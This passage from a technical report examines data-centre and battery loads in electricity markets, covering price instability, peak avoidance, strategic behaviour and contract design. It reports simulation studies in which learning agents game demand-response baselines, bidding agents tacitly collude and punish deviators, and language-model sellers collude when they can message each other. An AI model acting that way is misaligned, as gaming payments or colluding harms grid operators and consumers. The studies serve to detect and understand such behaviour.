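Other simulations covered a day of five-minute prices in a market averaging 4 GW. When nearly all demand responded to price and generators' costs rose steeply, volatility was 51 times its level in the same market with fixed demand. With 70% of the original fixed demand still in place and costs that rose less steeply, volatility was 2.3 times as high as with fixed demand. The cost and demand curves were invented, so these figures illustrate the mechanism but do not predict what a real market would do.

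### What automation changes

People respond to electricity prices slowly and at different price levels. Software can make their responses faster and more alike. Suppose 1,000 MW of computational load is spread across sites that each switch off when the price exceeds their breakeven point. If the breakeven points are spread evenly over a range of $20 per megawatt-hour, each extra dollar removes 50 MW. If similar hardware and software narrow the range to $2, each extra dollar removes 500 MW. With generators that add 100 MW per dollar, the ratio of demand response to supply response, $b/c$, rises from 0.5 to 5. Outside the $2 range, all the load is already on or already off, so the swings stop growing at 1,000 MW.

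Speed has a separate effect. If only a share $s$ of customers adjusts in each period while the rest carry on as before, the price error changes each period by the factor

$$1 - s\left(1 + \frac{b}{c}\right)$$

With $b/c = 5$ and a tenth of customers adjusting in each period, the factor is 0.4 and the error fades smoothly. If all customers adjust at once, the factor is −5. The market is stable only while fewer than a third adjust in the same period. A market that has been stable for years because its customers were slow could therefore become unstable when they automate, even if their preferences stay the same.

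*A Critical Review of Grid Integration Challenges and Flexibility Opportunities* (2026) warns that shared scheduling software could also make distant data centres disconnect or reconnect at the same time. Copied UPS settings have a similar effect.

### Texas: mines, prices and peak charges

The clearest field evidence of computational loads responding to price comes from Bitcoin mines. Majumder (2026), in *Hashprice moderates the electricity demand response of Bitcoin miners*, studied hourly data from three zones of the Texas grid in 2021 and 2022. The mines kept running at low electricity prices and began to shut down above a threshold price that rose with expected mining revenue. In the range where they responded, a 1% increase in the electricity price cut their demand by about 0.5% when mining revenue was low, by 0.3% when it was at its median and by almost nothing when it was high.

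These elasticities are too small to destabilise a whole market. If mines made up 5% of demand and had an elasticity of −0.5, they would add only 0.025 to the elasticity of total demand. That would push the ratio above one only where generators had almost no more power to offer. Hourly data from whole zones would also hide swings within the hour. The threshold matters more for the future, since a larger group of machines with similar breakeven prices would respond much more sharply when the electricity price was near that level.

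Texas also gives large customers a reason to cut demand at system peaks, because it divides the cost of its transmission network according to each customer's demand during the highest peak in each of four summer months. In 2023 the charge was about $67,000 per megawatt, so a 100 MW site that switched off at all four peaks would have saved about $6.7 million. Those peaks usually occur on summer afternoons, when Majumder found that mines used about 39% less power in 2022 and about 9% less in 2021.

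Customers who avoid a peak can create another one. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Coincident Peak Pricing in Electricity Markets*, give a minimal case with two customers who must each put all their demand into one of two periods. If both choose the first, it becomes the peak, so both move to the second, and so on without end. They then simulated 5,000 MW of flexible load on the Texas peak day of 2023, under two rules:

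- Customers who reacted to the others' latest schedules lowered the peak by 2.15% on average. When each could rise only 20% above its average demand, they raised the peak by up to 1.08%.
- Customers who reacted to the average of the others' past behaviour lowered the peak by 5.53% on average, and by at least 4.9% in every case.

Many customers buy peak forecasts from specialist firms. In the simulation, when the forecast ignored customers' own reactions, they all moved demand away from the same hours and created secondary peaks in nearby hours. A forecast that allowed for those reactions avoided this, and results were best when some customers followed each kind of forecast. Zhang and colleagues report that the timing of the real Texas peak has become harder to predict since 2024, partly because more customers are trying to avoid it.

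### Vehicles and batteries following one signal

Field trials with electric vehicles and home batteries show synchronised responses more directly. *Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks* (Hirth, 2026) lists six field studies of vehicle charging, five of which found new local peaks. In four of those five, the peak appeared under a timetable of cheap and expensive hours set long in advance. *The overlooked price feedback* (Hirth, 2026) reviews a British trial of 708 home batteries in which electricity was cheap from 2 am to 5 am. Demand peaked at 2 am, about 40% higher than the evening peak had been before the batteries were installed.

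These trials support the claim that one signal can synchronise many agents. They provide little evidence about growing oscillations, because a timetable does not change in response to the demand it causes.

The imbalance price, which European grid operators charge or pay companies for departing from their schedules, matches the feedback loop more closely. According to TenneT's *Balancing markets*, TenneT publishes this price in real time and lets companies depart from their schedules if that helps the system. *Herd Behavior in Decentralized Balancing Models* (Bruninx, Decuyper and colleagues, 2026) simulated a growing fleet of batteries on the Belgian grid, using market data from 2023. The price changed every minute and reached the batteries after a short delay. The batteries charged or discharged at full power whenever the price crossed their thresholds.

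The first 200 MW of batteries cut the grid operator's balancing costs by about 12.5%. Beyond that, the batteries increasingly overshot, and the operator had to pay other providers to correct the overshoot. From 450 MW, costs were higher than with no batteries, but the batteries still made a profit, so their owners would have had no financial reason to stop. The swings also largely cancelled out over 15 minutes, the period Belgium uses to calculate payments, so the bills did not reflect the minute-by-minute imbalance the operator had to correct.

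Replacing the batteries' fixed thresholds with learning does not necessarily solve the problem. *Insights from Game Theory into the Impact of Smart Balancing* (2025) models two companies that learn from experience whether to respond to the imbalance price. In a significant fraction of the games, the companies settled into behaviour that overcorrected the imbalance and created one in the opposite direction.

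Field evidence on price response at today's scale is more favourable. *Speculative Imbalance Positions by Non-Physical Traders* (2026) reviews German evidence that higher imbalance prices went with smaller imbalances, and that traders' reactions to published imbalances reduced the largest ones. Germany prohibits deliberate departures from schedule, but Tolstrup, Úbeda and Hebb (2026), in *Study on passive balancing and publication of price information*, conclude that such reactions happen even where the law forbids them. Overall, the evidence suggests that price response helps until its total size approaches the imbalance it is correcting, though the evidence that larger responses do harm comes from simulations.

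### Bids submitted before the price

The most direct remedy is for customers to tell the operator in advance how much they would use at each price. The operator can then solve $a - bp = cp$. In the unstable example, this gives the matching price of 45.5 in the first period, and the price stays there.

Retailers can bid on their customers' behalf, and Hirth argues that this undermines most predictions of new peaks. Of 38 simulation studies of vehicle charging, 34 treated prices as fixed. Hirth simulated German homes where half the households charge a car when power is cheap. With fixed prices, the local peak rose by 260% after allowing for the cars' extra consumption. When prices took account of the charging, the peak rose by only 5%, because charging in a cheap hour made that hour more expensive and spread the cars across the night. With home batteries, the peak rose by 83% under fixed prices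 but fell by 6% when prices took account of the batteries.

Prices respond to demand in both Hirth's model and the one by Roozbehani and colleagues, but the models produce opposite results because the timing differs. Hirth's prices already include the customers' response, while prices in the Roozbehani model adjust to it one period later. Hirth's result therefore depends on retailers predicting the response correctly. Hirth's simulations calculate the equilibrium directly, so they cannot show whether a real market would reach it, and Hirth mentions anecdotal evidence that today's retailers do not anticipate how price-responsive cars will behave.

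Hirth also finds an exception for local clusters. If the same share of households has cars but they are concentrated in a quarter as many neighbourhoods, the local peak rises by about three quarters, because demand in a few crowded places barely affects a national price. Data centres are also highly clustered, as in northern Virginia. Locational prices, which vary across the network, should reduce this problem for them as long as the bottleneck is on a part of the grid that the price covers.

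Bidding removes the delay caused by outdated demand figures, but demand can still swing because a load's need for power depends on when it last ran. Suppose 1,000 MW of cooling equipment has to run in one of every two periods. Ideally, half of it runs in each. If a price spike keeps all of it off for one period, all of it must run in the next and none needs to run in the one after. Its demand then alternates between 0 and 1,000 MW, even though every auction matches the bids it receives. Computing jobs with similar deadlines could cause the same swings after being paused together.

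Identical batteries cause a related problem. A large fleet evens out prices across several hours, so owners have no reason to prefer one of those hours for charging. If one hour becomes slightly cheaper, every battery charges in that hour. Retailers correct their bids, that hour becomes the most expensive, and the batteries all switch to another. Hirth notes that this does not happen if the retailer controls the batteries directly, because it can carry out the schedule it bid.

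Repeated bidding can fail to converge. *Multi-scale Transactive Control In Interconnected Bulk Power Systems* (Chassin, 2017) simulates stable, borderline and unstable cases of price negotiation between loads and suppliers. Chassin also designed strategies to make the negotiations converge, including one for an operator whose estimate of the demand curve is off by 10%.

### Fixed demand, ramp limits and staggered responses

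Roozbehani and colleagues found that inelastic demand, which does not respond to price, has a stabilising effect. This effect is clearest when inelastic demand replaces flexible demand, as in their simulations. Adding inelastic demand while keeping the flexible demand may not help. In the worked example, another 50 MW of fixed demand raises the price but leaves $b/c$ unchanged. On a real grid, it could make the market less stable, because generators close to full output can add less output for each extra dollar, which lowers $c$. New AI data centres that do not respond to prices would therefore not necessarily stabilise a market that also contains large flexible loads.

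Ramp limits also reduce customers' effective response. With a limit of 5 MW per period in the example with $b = 1.2$, the swing in demand from one period to the next eventually grows to 5 MW and stays there. That may be enough, since a grid can absorb a small regular swing. But slower customers are less useful when a power station fails or the wind drops, and Roozbehani and colleagues accept that a grid with volatile supply may need more responsive demand.

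Forward contracts protect a customer's budget more than they protect the market. Suppose a data centre has bought 100 MW in advance at $50 per megawatt-hour. If the current price rises to $300 and it can sell the power back, it gains by pausing any work worth less than $300 per megawatt-hour, just as it would without the contract, so the slope $b$ is the same. Only a contract that charges $50 per megawatt-hour for whatever the site uses would remove the response, but the grid would then also lose the site's help during shortages.

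Staggering the responses deals with the instability more directly. In the example with $b = 1.2$, if a random half of customers adjusts in each period, the error factor changes from −1.2 to −0.1 and prices settle almost at once. Customers still respond fully within a few periods, but those who wait pay the wrong price in the meantime, so each would prefer to adjust immediately while others wait. Zhang and colleagues suggest that grid operators instead publish smoothed probabilities of a peak, so that customers would react to average behaviour without anyone having to wait.

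A price can also spread demand if it rises with each customer's own use, as in *A Linear Pricing Mechanism for Load Management in Day-Ahead Retail Energy Markets* (2025). With ordinary prices of $30 per MWh in one hour and $32 in the next, a customer that needs 10 MWh over the two hours buys it all in the first. If it also pays $0.50 times the square of its use in each hour, its cheapest choice is 6 MWh in the first hour and 4 MWh in the second. Identical customers would all make this choice, but their demand would still be split across both hours.

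The Netherlands changes its pricing rule when companies' responses overshoot. According to Doucet (2023), a company there normally earns money by departing from its schedule in the direction that helps balance the grid. If the grid operator has to call on reserves in both directions within one settlement period, separate prices apply to surpluses and shortfalls, which limits the reward for such departures. This is meant to stop companies from reversing the sign of the area control error. A company cannot be sure which rule will apply until the period ends, so the risk of losing the reward discourages it from joining a response that is already large enough.

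## Strategic behaviour: hidden information, free-riding and market power

An agent behaves strategically when its best choice depends on what it thinks other agents will do, as when a company ignores the Dutch imbalance price because it expects too many others to respond. Strategic agents can harm a shared grid even when prices are stable and every controller works as designed. They can leave others to bear the cost of protecting the grid, or profit from information the grid operator lacks. The largest can also move prices in their own favour.

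### The disconnection game

Suppose a voltage dip reaches 60 data centres of 25 MW each, or 1,500 MW in total (all figures in this example are invented). Switching to battery costs a site $500 in wear and staff time. Staying connected carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of dropping servers and losing $2 million, an expected loss of $2,000. Each site therefore saves $1,500 on average by switching to battery.

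The departures also harm the grid, through emergency changes to generation and a small risk of a wider outage. Let this harm grow with the square of $k$, the number of sites that leave:

$$H(k) = 100\,k^2 \text{ dollars}$$

We assume that the 60 sites share all of this harm equally. In practice other customers would bear much of it, so the assumption overstates the sites' reason to stay.

| Cost to one site | All the others stay | All the others leave |
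|---|---|---|
| It stays | $2,000 | $7,802 |
| It leaves | $502 | $6,500 |

Leaving is cheaper for a site in both columns and for any number of departures in between. The last site to leave adds $11,900 to the harm but bears only $198 of that. All 60 therefore leave, which saves them $90,000 in total and causes $360,000 of harm. Each pays $6,500 instead of the $2,000 it would have paid if all had stayed. Better predictions of what the other sites will do would not help, because leaving is each site's best choice whatever the others do.

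The cheapest outcome overall is for seven or eight sites to leave, since the grid can absorb a loss of up to 200 MW at little cost. Several changes would bring the total down from 60:

- **A penalty.** A charge of $1,500 per transfer keeps every site connected. A charge of $1,400 stops only half of them.
- **A payment.** Paying each site $1,500 to stay costs $90,000 per dip, a quarter of the harm it prevents.
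- **Better equipment.** If the chance of dropping servers falls below 1 in 4,000, staying costs less than a transfer.

Owners may still not buy the equipment. Suppose an upgrade lowers the risk to 1 in 10,000 and there are ten such dips a year. If all 60 sites install it, each saves $63,000 a year, but a site that installs it alone saves only about $5,000. If the upgrade costs $20,000 a year, the group would be much better off if everyone installed it, but each owner would do better to skip it and let the others pay for their own upgrades.

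Because dips recur, the sites could in principle cooperate by threatening to leave at every later dip if anyone leaves at this one. With these figures, the threat works if each site gives its costs at the next dip at least a quarter of the weight it gives its costs now. But each site would have to know who had left and change its own behaviour in response, which a site that leaves at a fixed voltage threshold cannot do.

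The payment has a different weakness because only a site's owner knows whether its equipment can already ride through the dip safely. If it can, the owner would keep the site connected for free, but gains by claiming to need $1,500.

### What the grid operator cannot see

Protection settings are the best-documented gap in operators' knowledge. ERCOT could not see the settings that shut down mines in west Texas, and Dominion had to install its own meters to learn how individual data centres respond. The owners may never have had to report their settings, and neither case shows that they hid them for gain.

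Digihost, a cryptocurrency company, connected its load to a power plant in New York from February to April 2022 without first submitting a proposal to the state's grid operator. In August 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates US wholesale electricity markets, approved a $45,000 penalty. Digihost accepted the facts but neither admitted nor denied a violation.

Workload plans are private too. Xie and colleagues note that planners often don't know exactly how flexible a data centre will be when supply is short. There is no public case of an owner harming the grid by concealing a planned training run, but few outsiders could notice one.

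Connection requests can mislead planners without anyone making a false statement. A developer who wants one 500 MW site may apply to three utilities and build wherever power is available first. If each utility counts the request, regional forecasts rise by 1,500 MW. Xie and colleagues describe applying to several utilities as rational risk management for the developer, but it can lead planners to buy too much generation. They do not count duplicate data-centre requests. Their closest figure is for wind, solar and storage projects, whose developers also join several queues. Historically, less than a quarter of the projects in those queues have reached operation.

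### Inflated baselines and unreliable promises

Demand response usually pays a customer for using less than its baseline, the amount it would otherwise have used. Nobody can observe that amount directly, so programmes estimate it from earlier use, which gives customers a reason to use more while the programme is measuring their baseline.

Suppose a site normally draws 100 MW but draws 120 MW for one hour on each of the five days that set its baseline. The extra 100 megawatt-hours cost it $5,000 at $50 per megawatt-hour. It then returns to 100 MW. If the programme pays the same rate for one hour on each of the next 20 days, the site collects $20,000 for reductions it never made.

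FERC accused Rumford Paper, a New England paper mill, of fraudulently inflating its baseline to claim larger reductions. In 2013 the company settled for a $10 million penalty and repaid $2.8 million. FERC also pursued Competitive Energy Services for planning the scheme and helping to carry it out, and settled with it in 2020. A data centre could raise its baseline more easily than a paper mill, because the filler calculations that smooth training swings can increase its power use at any time. There is no public record of a data centre doing this.

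Learning software can develop a similar strategy without being instructed to. *PowerMarketJax* (Pan, Qin and colleagues, 2026) simulated a local market in which a network operator pays battery fleets to relieve overloaded lines. The software controlling the fleets learned to schedule charging that added load to the congested line, so the operator had to buy relief more often. With 24 fleets, the share of periods with a purchase rose from 5.0% to 18.7%. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers excluded this charging from the baseline.

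A customer or its agent can also promise a reduction that it cannot deliver. Voltus, which pools demand response from many customers, settled such a case with the regulator, FERC, in January 2025. The order required Voltus to return $7.1 million and pay a $10.9 million penalty (FERC, 2025). According to RTO Insider's *Voltus Agrees to $18M Fine to Settle DR Tariff Violations in MISO* (2025), the case concerned false registrations and overstated capacity between 2017 and 2021. MISO, the grid operator for much of the central United States, has since tightened its tests. According to the Troutman Energy Report, FERC accepted stricter rules in November 2025 for customers who want to avoid proving their reductions in a real test.

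A much larger case concerns energy efficiency, where companies sell permanent reductions in demand. In April 2026 FERC ordered American Efficient to pay a $722 million penalty and return about $410 million, nearly all of it to PJM, for a programme that FERC said caused no reductions. Mondaq's *What Regulators Can't See* puts the company's share of PJM's energy efficiency market at over 70%, so if FERC is right, most of what PJM paid for in that market for years did not exist. American Efficient denies wrongdoing, and the case is still pending.

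### When one side moves first

Economists use leader-follower models, also called Stackelberg games, when one party sets terms and others then choose their best response. A grid operator leads when it publishes prices in advance. A good leader works out how the followers will respond to its terms before it sets them.

In *Social Welfare in Battery Charging Games*, Krogmann, Lenzner and colleagues (2025) studied an operator that sets a price for each period and household battery owners who then plan when to charge and discharge. The operator wants to use as much surplus renewable energy as possible, while each owner wants profit. An equilibrium is a set of plans in which no owner can gain by changing only their own plan.

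The results use two ratios. The price of stability divides the largest amount of energy the network could use by the amount it uses in the best equilibrium. The price of anarchy does the same for the worst equilibrium. A value of 1 means that selfish choices waste none of the energy the network could use, and 2 means they waste half of it. Both ratios are worst cases over all networks, so a typical network may do much better.

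| Prices | Price of stability | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|
| Two periods, rising | 1 | 2 |
| Two periods, falling | Unlimited | Unlimited |
| $T$ periods (more than two), rising | At least $T/2$, rounded down | Unlimited, but at most $T$ if $T-1$ batteries can cooperate |
| $T$ periods, all the same | 1 | Unlimited |
| $T$ periods, negative in a surplus and positive in a shortage | Unlimited | Unlimited |

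Rising prices can lead the owner of even a single battery to act against the network's interest. Suppose four periods alternate between surplus and shortage, with prices of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The network benefits most if the battery charges and discharges twice, which earns the owner 2. The owner instead charges in the first period and discharges in the last, because that earns 3, and the network uses half as much surplus energy. With more than two periods, rising prices may also produce no equilibrium, so that some owner always wants to change its plan.

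Equal prices allow the best outcome but give no incentive to choose it, because no plan earns anything. The model leaves out energy losses and the physics of power flow, and its prices do not respond to demand. It therefore shows that simple price schedules can fail badly, but not how often they would.

A very large data centre can become the leader itself. If it knows how the operator calculates prices, it can choose where to run its computing so that the calculation produces a lower bill. Brenner, Roald and Amin (2025), in *Strategic Data Center Load Shifting*, give an example with two unconnected zones. Each has 800 megawatt-hours (MWh) of ordinary demand, and the data centre starts with 400 MWh in zone A. Zone A has 1,000 MWh of free generation and then 200 MWh at $25. In zone B, all power costs $40. The results follow from these figures:

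| | All computing in A | Half moved to B |
|---|---|---|
| Price in A | $25 | $0 |
| Price in B | $40 | $40 |
| Data centre's bill | $10,000 | $8,000 |
| Cost of generating the power | $37,000 | $40,000 |

The data centre moves work to the more expensive zone because this makes the $25 generator unnecessary and lowers the price of the power it still buys in A. The data centre saves $2,000, but the move adds $3,000 to the cost of generation. Other customers in A also gain because their price falls to zero, while generators there lose $25,000 of profit.

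New power lines may not solve this. In a second example from the same paper, 100 MW of new line capacity between the zones would cut generation costs by $1,000 if the computing stayed where it was. But the data centre shifts another 100 MW, and costs stay the same. With 200 MW of line capacity, shifting is no longer profitable and the conflict disappears.

The conflict arises only if the customer is large and flexible. Brenner, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Spatial Load Shifting and Market Efficiency*, prove that it cannot occur if the shift is too small to change which generators or lines are at their limits. In their three-zone example, a customer with limited flexibility lowered both its own cost and the system's. With more flexibility, it could choose between two plans. The one it preferred was better for it by only 7 cents per MWh, in the paper's normalised units, but cost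 the system $3.93 more. A small payment could therefore have changed its choice. On a test grid with 73 connection points, shifting lowered system costs in most hours but raised them in some.

Both papers assume that the data centre knows everything about the market calculation. Real grid operators do not publish all of its inputs in advance, and nobody has shown a real data centre moving work for this purpose.

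### Bidding software and market power

Sellers, by contrast, use market power to raise the price, by withholding supply or bidding above cost. This affects data centres mainly as buyers, but those that sell battery power or demand response could also raise prices this way. When companies keep prices high together without an agreement, economists call it tacit collusion.

People have colluded in electricity markets without machine-learning software. *Machine Learning for Detecting Collusion and Capacity Withholding in Wholesale Electricity Markets* (2025) describes a scheme in the Campania region of Italy in 2010. The three owners of four power-station units deliberately lost the day-ahead auction and took turns selling in a later market, where the average price was about two and a half times as high.

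Software may be able to learn to collude by trial and error. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, trained four generator agents on a seven-node grid in 18 set-ups, with 100,000 rounds of bidding in each. The agents could not communicate when they bid. Prices rose above the competitive level, especially where power lines were full. This alone does not prove collusion, because a generator behind a full line can raise its price without help from the others.

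The researchers therefore picked three suspicious set-ups and forced one agent in each to maximise its immediate profit. In two, rivals cut their bids, which reduced that agent's profit, and then went back to bidding high. This looks like punishment for deviating. When the researchers removed the agents' memory and most of their concern for future profit, the punishment disappeared, but bids did not consistently fall. The high prices in those two set-ups therefore came partly from the full lines. In the third, the researchers found only ordinary market power.

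Seredyński and Tsaousoglou call their results an alarm bell rather than conclusive evidence. They adapted their grid from one designed to make collusion possible, and they kept demand constant. During training, the software that scored each agent's choices could also use joint market information, which competing companies would not normally share.

The larger simulations by Pan and colleagues show how much such results depend on the algorithm and the market. On a model of the British grid with 66 generators, agents learned to bid about 1.5 times their costs in the day-ahead market. On two other test grids, they bid between 1.07 and 1.29 times their costs. In the British real-time market, agents using one algorithm learned to bid 1.04 times their costs, while those using three others bid between 1.24 and 1.40 times.

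The day-ahead result is also not clear evidence of collusion, because no generator could have earned more by changing its own bid alone. All 66 would have earned more by raising their bids together, but the agents did not discover this. Simulations can therefore understate market power as well as exaggerate it. Pan and colleagues warn against using their agents' behaviour to predict what real companies would do.

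*A Dual-Positive Monotone Parameterization for Multi-Segment Bids and a Validity Assessment Framework* (2026) raises the more basic objection that rising profits do not prove an agent has found its best bid. It proposes testing a learning generator against a rival that always bids at cost, because researchers can then calculate the best bid exactly and measure how far the agent falls short.

The evidence on language models is thinner. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) simulated a market in which five sellers and five buyers, all language models, traded an unnamed metal for 30 rounds. Sellers colluded significantly more when they could send each other messages. Mixing models did not always reduce collusion, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers compromised with buyers more than GPT-4.1 sellers did. Both models date from early 2025, so the difference may not hold for current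 models.

*Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (2026) simulates 100 daily electricity auctions with ten household sellers and ten buyers. Buyers can always get power from their utility at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, which limits what sellers can charge. The design is better suited to studying neighbours who trade solar energy than to studying the market power of large companies.

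The strongest field evidence comes from Australia, where competing battery owners often buy bidding software from the same supplier. Two products, Tesla Autobidder and Fluence Mosaic, run two-thirds of the battery capacity whose software supplier is known. In *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition*, Eschenbaum (2026) used five-minute bids from 2025 and 2026 to test whether battery owners had passed up profits. For each battery, he took capacity priced too high to sell, lowered its price to the market level and recalculated the whole market.

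In the evening peak, batteries passed up profitable sales that would have reduced the earnings of rivals using the same software, almost as if one company owned them all. The effect appeared only when one supplier's software ran more than about 30% of the battery capacity close to the market price. Eschenbaum estimates that this costs consumers about $5.5 million a year, assuming all other bids stay the same.

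He also tested whether the pattern came from something that all batteries share. If it did, random groups of similar batteries with different software should show it too, but none of 500 such groups explained the bids as well as shared software did. It is impossible to tell from the bids whether the suppliers designed the software to behave this way or the behaviour follows from shared settings. In either case, a regulator that looks only at who owns the batteries would miss the pattern.

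The case also complicates the usual remedy for hidden information, which is to publish it. In July 2025 Australia began publishing how much energy its batteries hold. Batteries then responded better to shortages, but the bids of those using the same software also became more similar.

### Is any of this adversarial?

| Behaviour | On real grids | In models only |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving together in a voltage dip | Data centres in Virginia, through fixed settings | Sites that weigh the cost and choose to leave |
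| Withholding information | An unapproved cryptocurrency load in New York; unreported protection settings | None needed |
| Duplicate connection requests | A known incentive, but no count for data centres | None needed |
| Inflating a baseline | A paper mill | Learning battery fleets |
| Overstating flexibility | Demand-response companies | None needed |
| Moving computing to lower prices | No public case | Data centres in small and medium test grids |
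| Keeping prices high | Australian batteries with shared software; Italian power stations | Learning generators; language models trading metal |

An agent is adversarial if it deceives another or works against the other's objective for gain. No publicly recorded conduct between data centres and grid operators clearly meets that definition. The data centre owners in Virginia gained nothing from PJM's imbalance. Digihost broke a connection rule, but FERC's summary does not mention deception. Cryptocurrency mines in Texas that switch off at the four summer peaks shift transmission costs to other customers, which is opportunistic, but the charging rules reward it.

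On the supply side, FERC investigated whether Terra-Gen, a power producer in California, had disconnected two of its plants from automatic generation control, or claimed unjustified outages, to avoid instructions to reduce output. In April 2026 Terra-Gen agreed to pay a $4.95 million penalty. It admitted breaking market rules but neither admitted nor denied manipulation.

A data centre that did something similar would be harder to catch. If it disconnected during a mild dip to avoid a costly obligation, its meter would show the same drop in demand as if it had disconnected to protect its servers. To tell the two apart, an investigator would need the site's protection settings and a record of when the owner last changed them.

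## Markets and contracts that settle competing demands

When electricity runs short, someone has to produce more or use less, and in a market, prices determine who does. A data centre that states its price for pausing computing gives the grid operator an alternative to paying generators to produce more. Contracts apply the same idea to commitments a data centre makes months or years ahead.

### How dispatch decides who gives way

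Suppose an area is short of $R$ megawatts for one hour. Each offer $i$ can provide up to $G_i$ megawatts at $c_i$ dollars per megawatt-hour (MWh), either by generating more or by using less. Dispatch chooses the amounts $g_i$ that solve

$$\min_g \sum_i c_i\,g_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i g_i = R, \qquad 0 \le g_i \le G_i$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ on the balance constraint, $\sum_i g_i = R$, is the extra cost if the shortfall grows by one megawatt, and the market uses it as the price. The cheapest solution accepts every offer priced below $\lambda$ in full and none priced above it.

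In this example, the area is 200 MW short. A generator offers 100 MW at $180 per MWh, and a cluster that trains AI models offers to cut 100 MW at $150. A live service, which must answer users immediately, would cut its 100 MW only at $2,000. The grid operator accepts the first two offers, so the live service does not have to cut its use. The table shows how the price depends on the shortfall.

| Shortfall | Training cluster cuts | Generator adds | Live service cuts | Price per MWh |
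|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 MW | 80 MW | 0 | 0 | $150 |
| 199 MW | 100 MW | 99 MW | 0 | $180 |
| 200 MW | 100 MW | 100 MW | 0 | $180 to $2,000 |
| 201 MW | 100 MW | 100 MW | 1 MW | $2,000 |

At exactly 200 MW, the multiplier can be any price between $180 and $2,000 without changing the schedule, because one megawatt less would save $180 and one more would cost $2,000. The operator therefore needs a rule to pick the price. If the price is $180, the highest offer accepted, the cluster earns $18,000 for pausing work worth $15,000, the generator covers its costs, and the live service keeps running.

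The whole schedule costs $33,000, and no other combination costs less. Cutting both data centres and leaving the generator idle would cost $215,000. The operator doesn't need to know what the cluster was training or why power is worth so much to the live service.

This result is efficient only if the offers reflect true costs, everyone delivers on time, and the cluster would otherwise have used the power it gives up. Inflated baselines violate the last condition. The schedule also must not harm people outside the market, as a sudden disconnection does.

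Full power lines make prices differ between places. Let $F_{ln}$ be the extra flow on line $l$ when location $n$ supplies one more megawatt, and let $\mu_l$ be the value of one more megawatt of capacity on that line. The locational price is then

$$\lambda_n = \lambda - \sum_l F_{ln}\,\mu_l$$

where $\lambda$ is now the price at a reference point, such as the generator's location. If the line from the generator to the short area can carry only 60 MW, the live service has to cut 40 MW. The price in the area rises to $2,000, while the generator still receives $180. The $1,820 difference is what another megawatt of line capacity would be worth in that hour.

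### Promises a data centre can sell

Dispatch can use the training cluster only if its owner has prepared it to respond. Markets and utilities therefore pay for promises in advance. Individual contracts differ, but these are typical terms:

| Instrument | What the data centre promises | Who or what triggers it, and how fast | How the buyer measures it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity payment | To cut to an agreed level in emergencies during a future year | Grid operator; 30 minutes to two hours in PJM | Meter reading against the agreed level | A charge for each missing megawatt |
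| Day-ahead and real-time energy | To use a scheduled amount of energy | Price; from a day ahead to five minutes | Energy used in each settlement period | The current price for any difference |
| Reserves and frequency services | To keep a cut ready | Operator's signal or grid frequency; half a second to about ten minutes | Power readings during the event | Lost payments, then exclusion |
| Interruptible tariff | To cut on request in return for a lower rate | Utility; minutes to hours | Meter reading against the agreed level | A penalty rate or loss of the discount |
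| Connection with curtailment | To accept cuts in return for earlier access | Utility or grid operator; minutes to a day | Meter reading against a changing limit | Loss of access |

PJM pays capacity sellers a fixed daily amount for being available, whether or not an emergency occurs. In the July 2026 auction, the price reached its cap of $325 per megawatt-day, according to PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). At that price, 100 MW of accredited demand response would earn about $11.9 million a year. PJM still bought 6,831 MW less than its reliability requirement, and the amount of demand response offered fell slightly, from 7,938 to 7,714 MW.

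The price cap is one possible reason for the shortage. New Project Media's *PJM auction hits price cap, clears 6.8 GW short of reliability requirement* reports that the price would have been $554.72 without the cap, and PJM says that a cap can reduce investment. More broadly, Julia Hoos of the consultancy Aurora Energy, quoted in *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows* (Howland, 2026), says the current system neither brings new capacity online nor stimulates demand response. Data centres also account for much of the demand PJM has to cover. *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (Howland, 2026) cites PJM's market monitor, which links them to nearly half of the $63.6 billion in capacity charges from the last four auctions.

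A capacity payment also does not guarantee that the promised capacity will be delivered. *Data Center Flexibility*, an industry analysis, reports that PJM's demand response delivered only 26% to 32% of the expected reductions during a severe winter storm in December 2022. Such shortfalls make grid operators cautious about relying on data centres as a new kind of flexible customer.

Texas has no capacity market, so a flexible data centre there depends more on energy prices and reserves. A company can buy its expected use a day ahead, then pay or receive the real-time price for any difference. PJM and ERCOT update real-time prices every five minutes, while European operators use the imbalance price. A high price gives a data centre a reason to cut its use without being instructed to, but many sites reacting to the same price can together cut more than the grid needs.

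Reserve services differ mainly in how fast they must respond. PJM's synchronised reserve and ERCOT's Contingency Reserve Service must respond within ten minutes. In Europe, frequency containment reserve must respond fully within 30 seconds of a large frequency deviation, automatic frequency restoration reserve within five minutes, and manual frequency restoration reserve within 12.5 minutes. ERCOT also pays some large customers to install relays that disconnect them within half a second if frequency falls to 59.7 Hz.

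Such a relay trips at a fixed threshold, as a UPS does, but ERCOT chooses the relay's threshold and knows in advance how much demand will disconnect. The relay acts only when the grid is short of power, so losing demand helps. After a load transfer, the grid has too much power and needs the opposite response.

Interruptible tariffs can reveal which customers are flexible without anyone inspecting their workloads. Suppose a utility offers a discount of $5 per MWh in exchange for the right to interrupt supply for 100 hours a year. A customer drawing a steady 1 MW saves about $43,800 a year. If the interruptions would cost the operator of a training cluster $15,000 and the operator of a live service $200,000, the first accepts the offer and the second refuses. ERCOT buys similar commitments through its Emergency Response Service, with 10 or 30 minutes' notice. According to *Data Center Flexibility*,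 however, most tariffs for large customers still reward steady use and pay no more for a fast, verified response than for a minimal one.

### Connecting sooner in exchange for cuts

A utility may be able to supply a data centre with 100 MW in nearly all hours, but unable to guarantee it in every hour until it builds a new line. A flexible connection lets the data centre start using the available supply before the line is built. In the Netherlands, TenneT sells a contract that guarantees full access in at least 85% of hours. In California, the utility PG&E has piloted software that forecasts local constraints up to 72 hours ahead and sends each site an hourly limit. If communication fails, the site returns to a fixed limit that the utility knows is safe.

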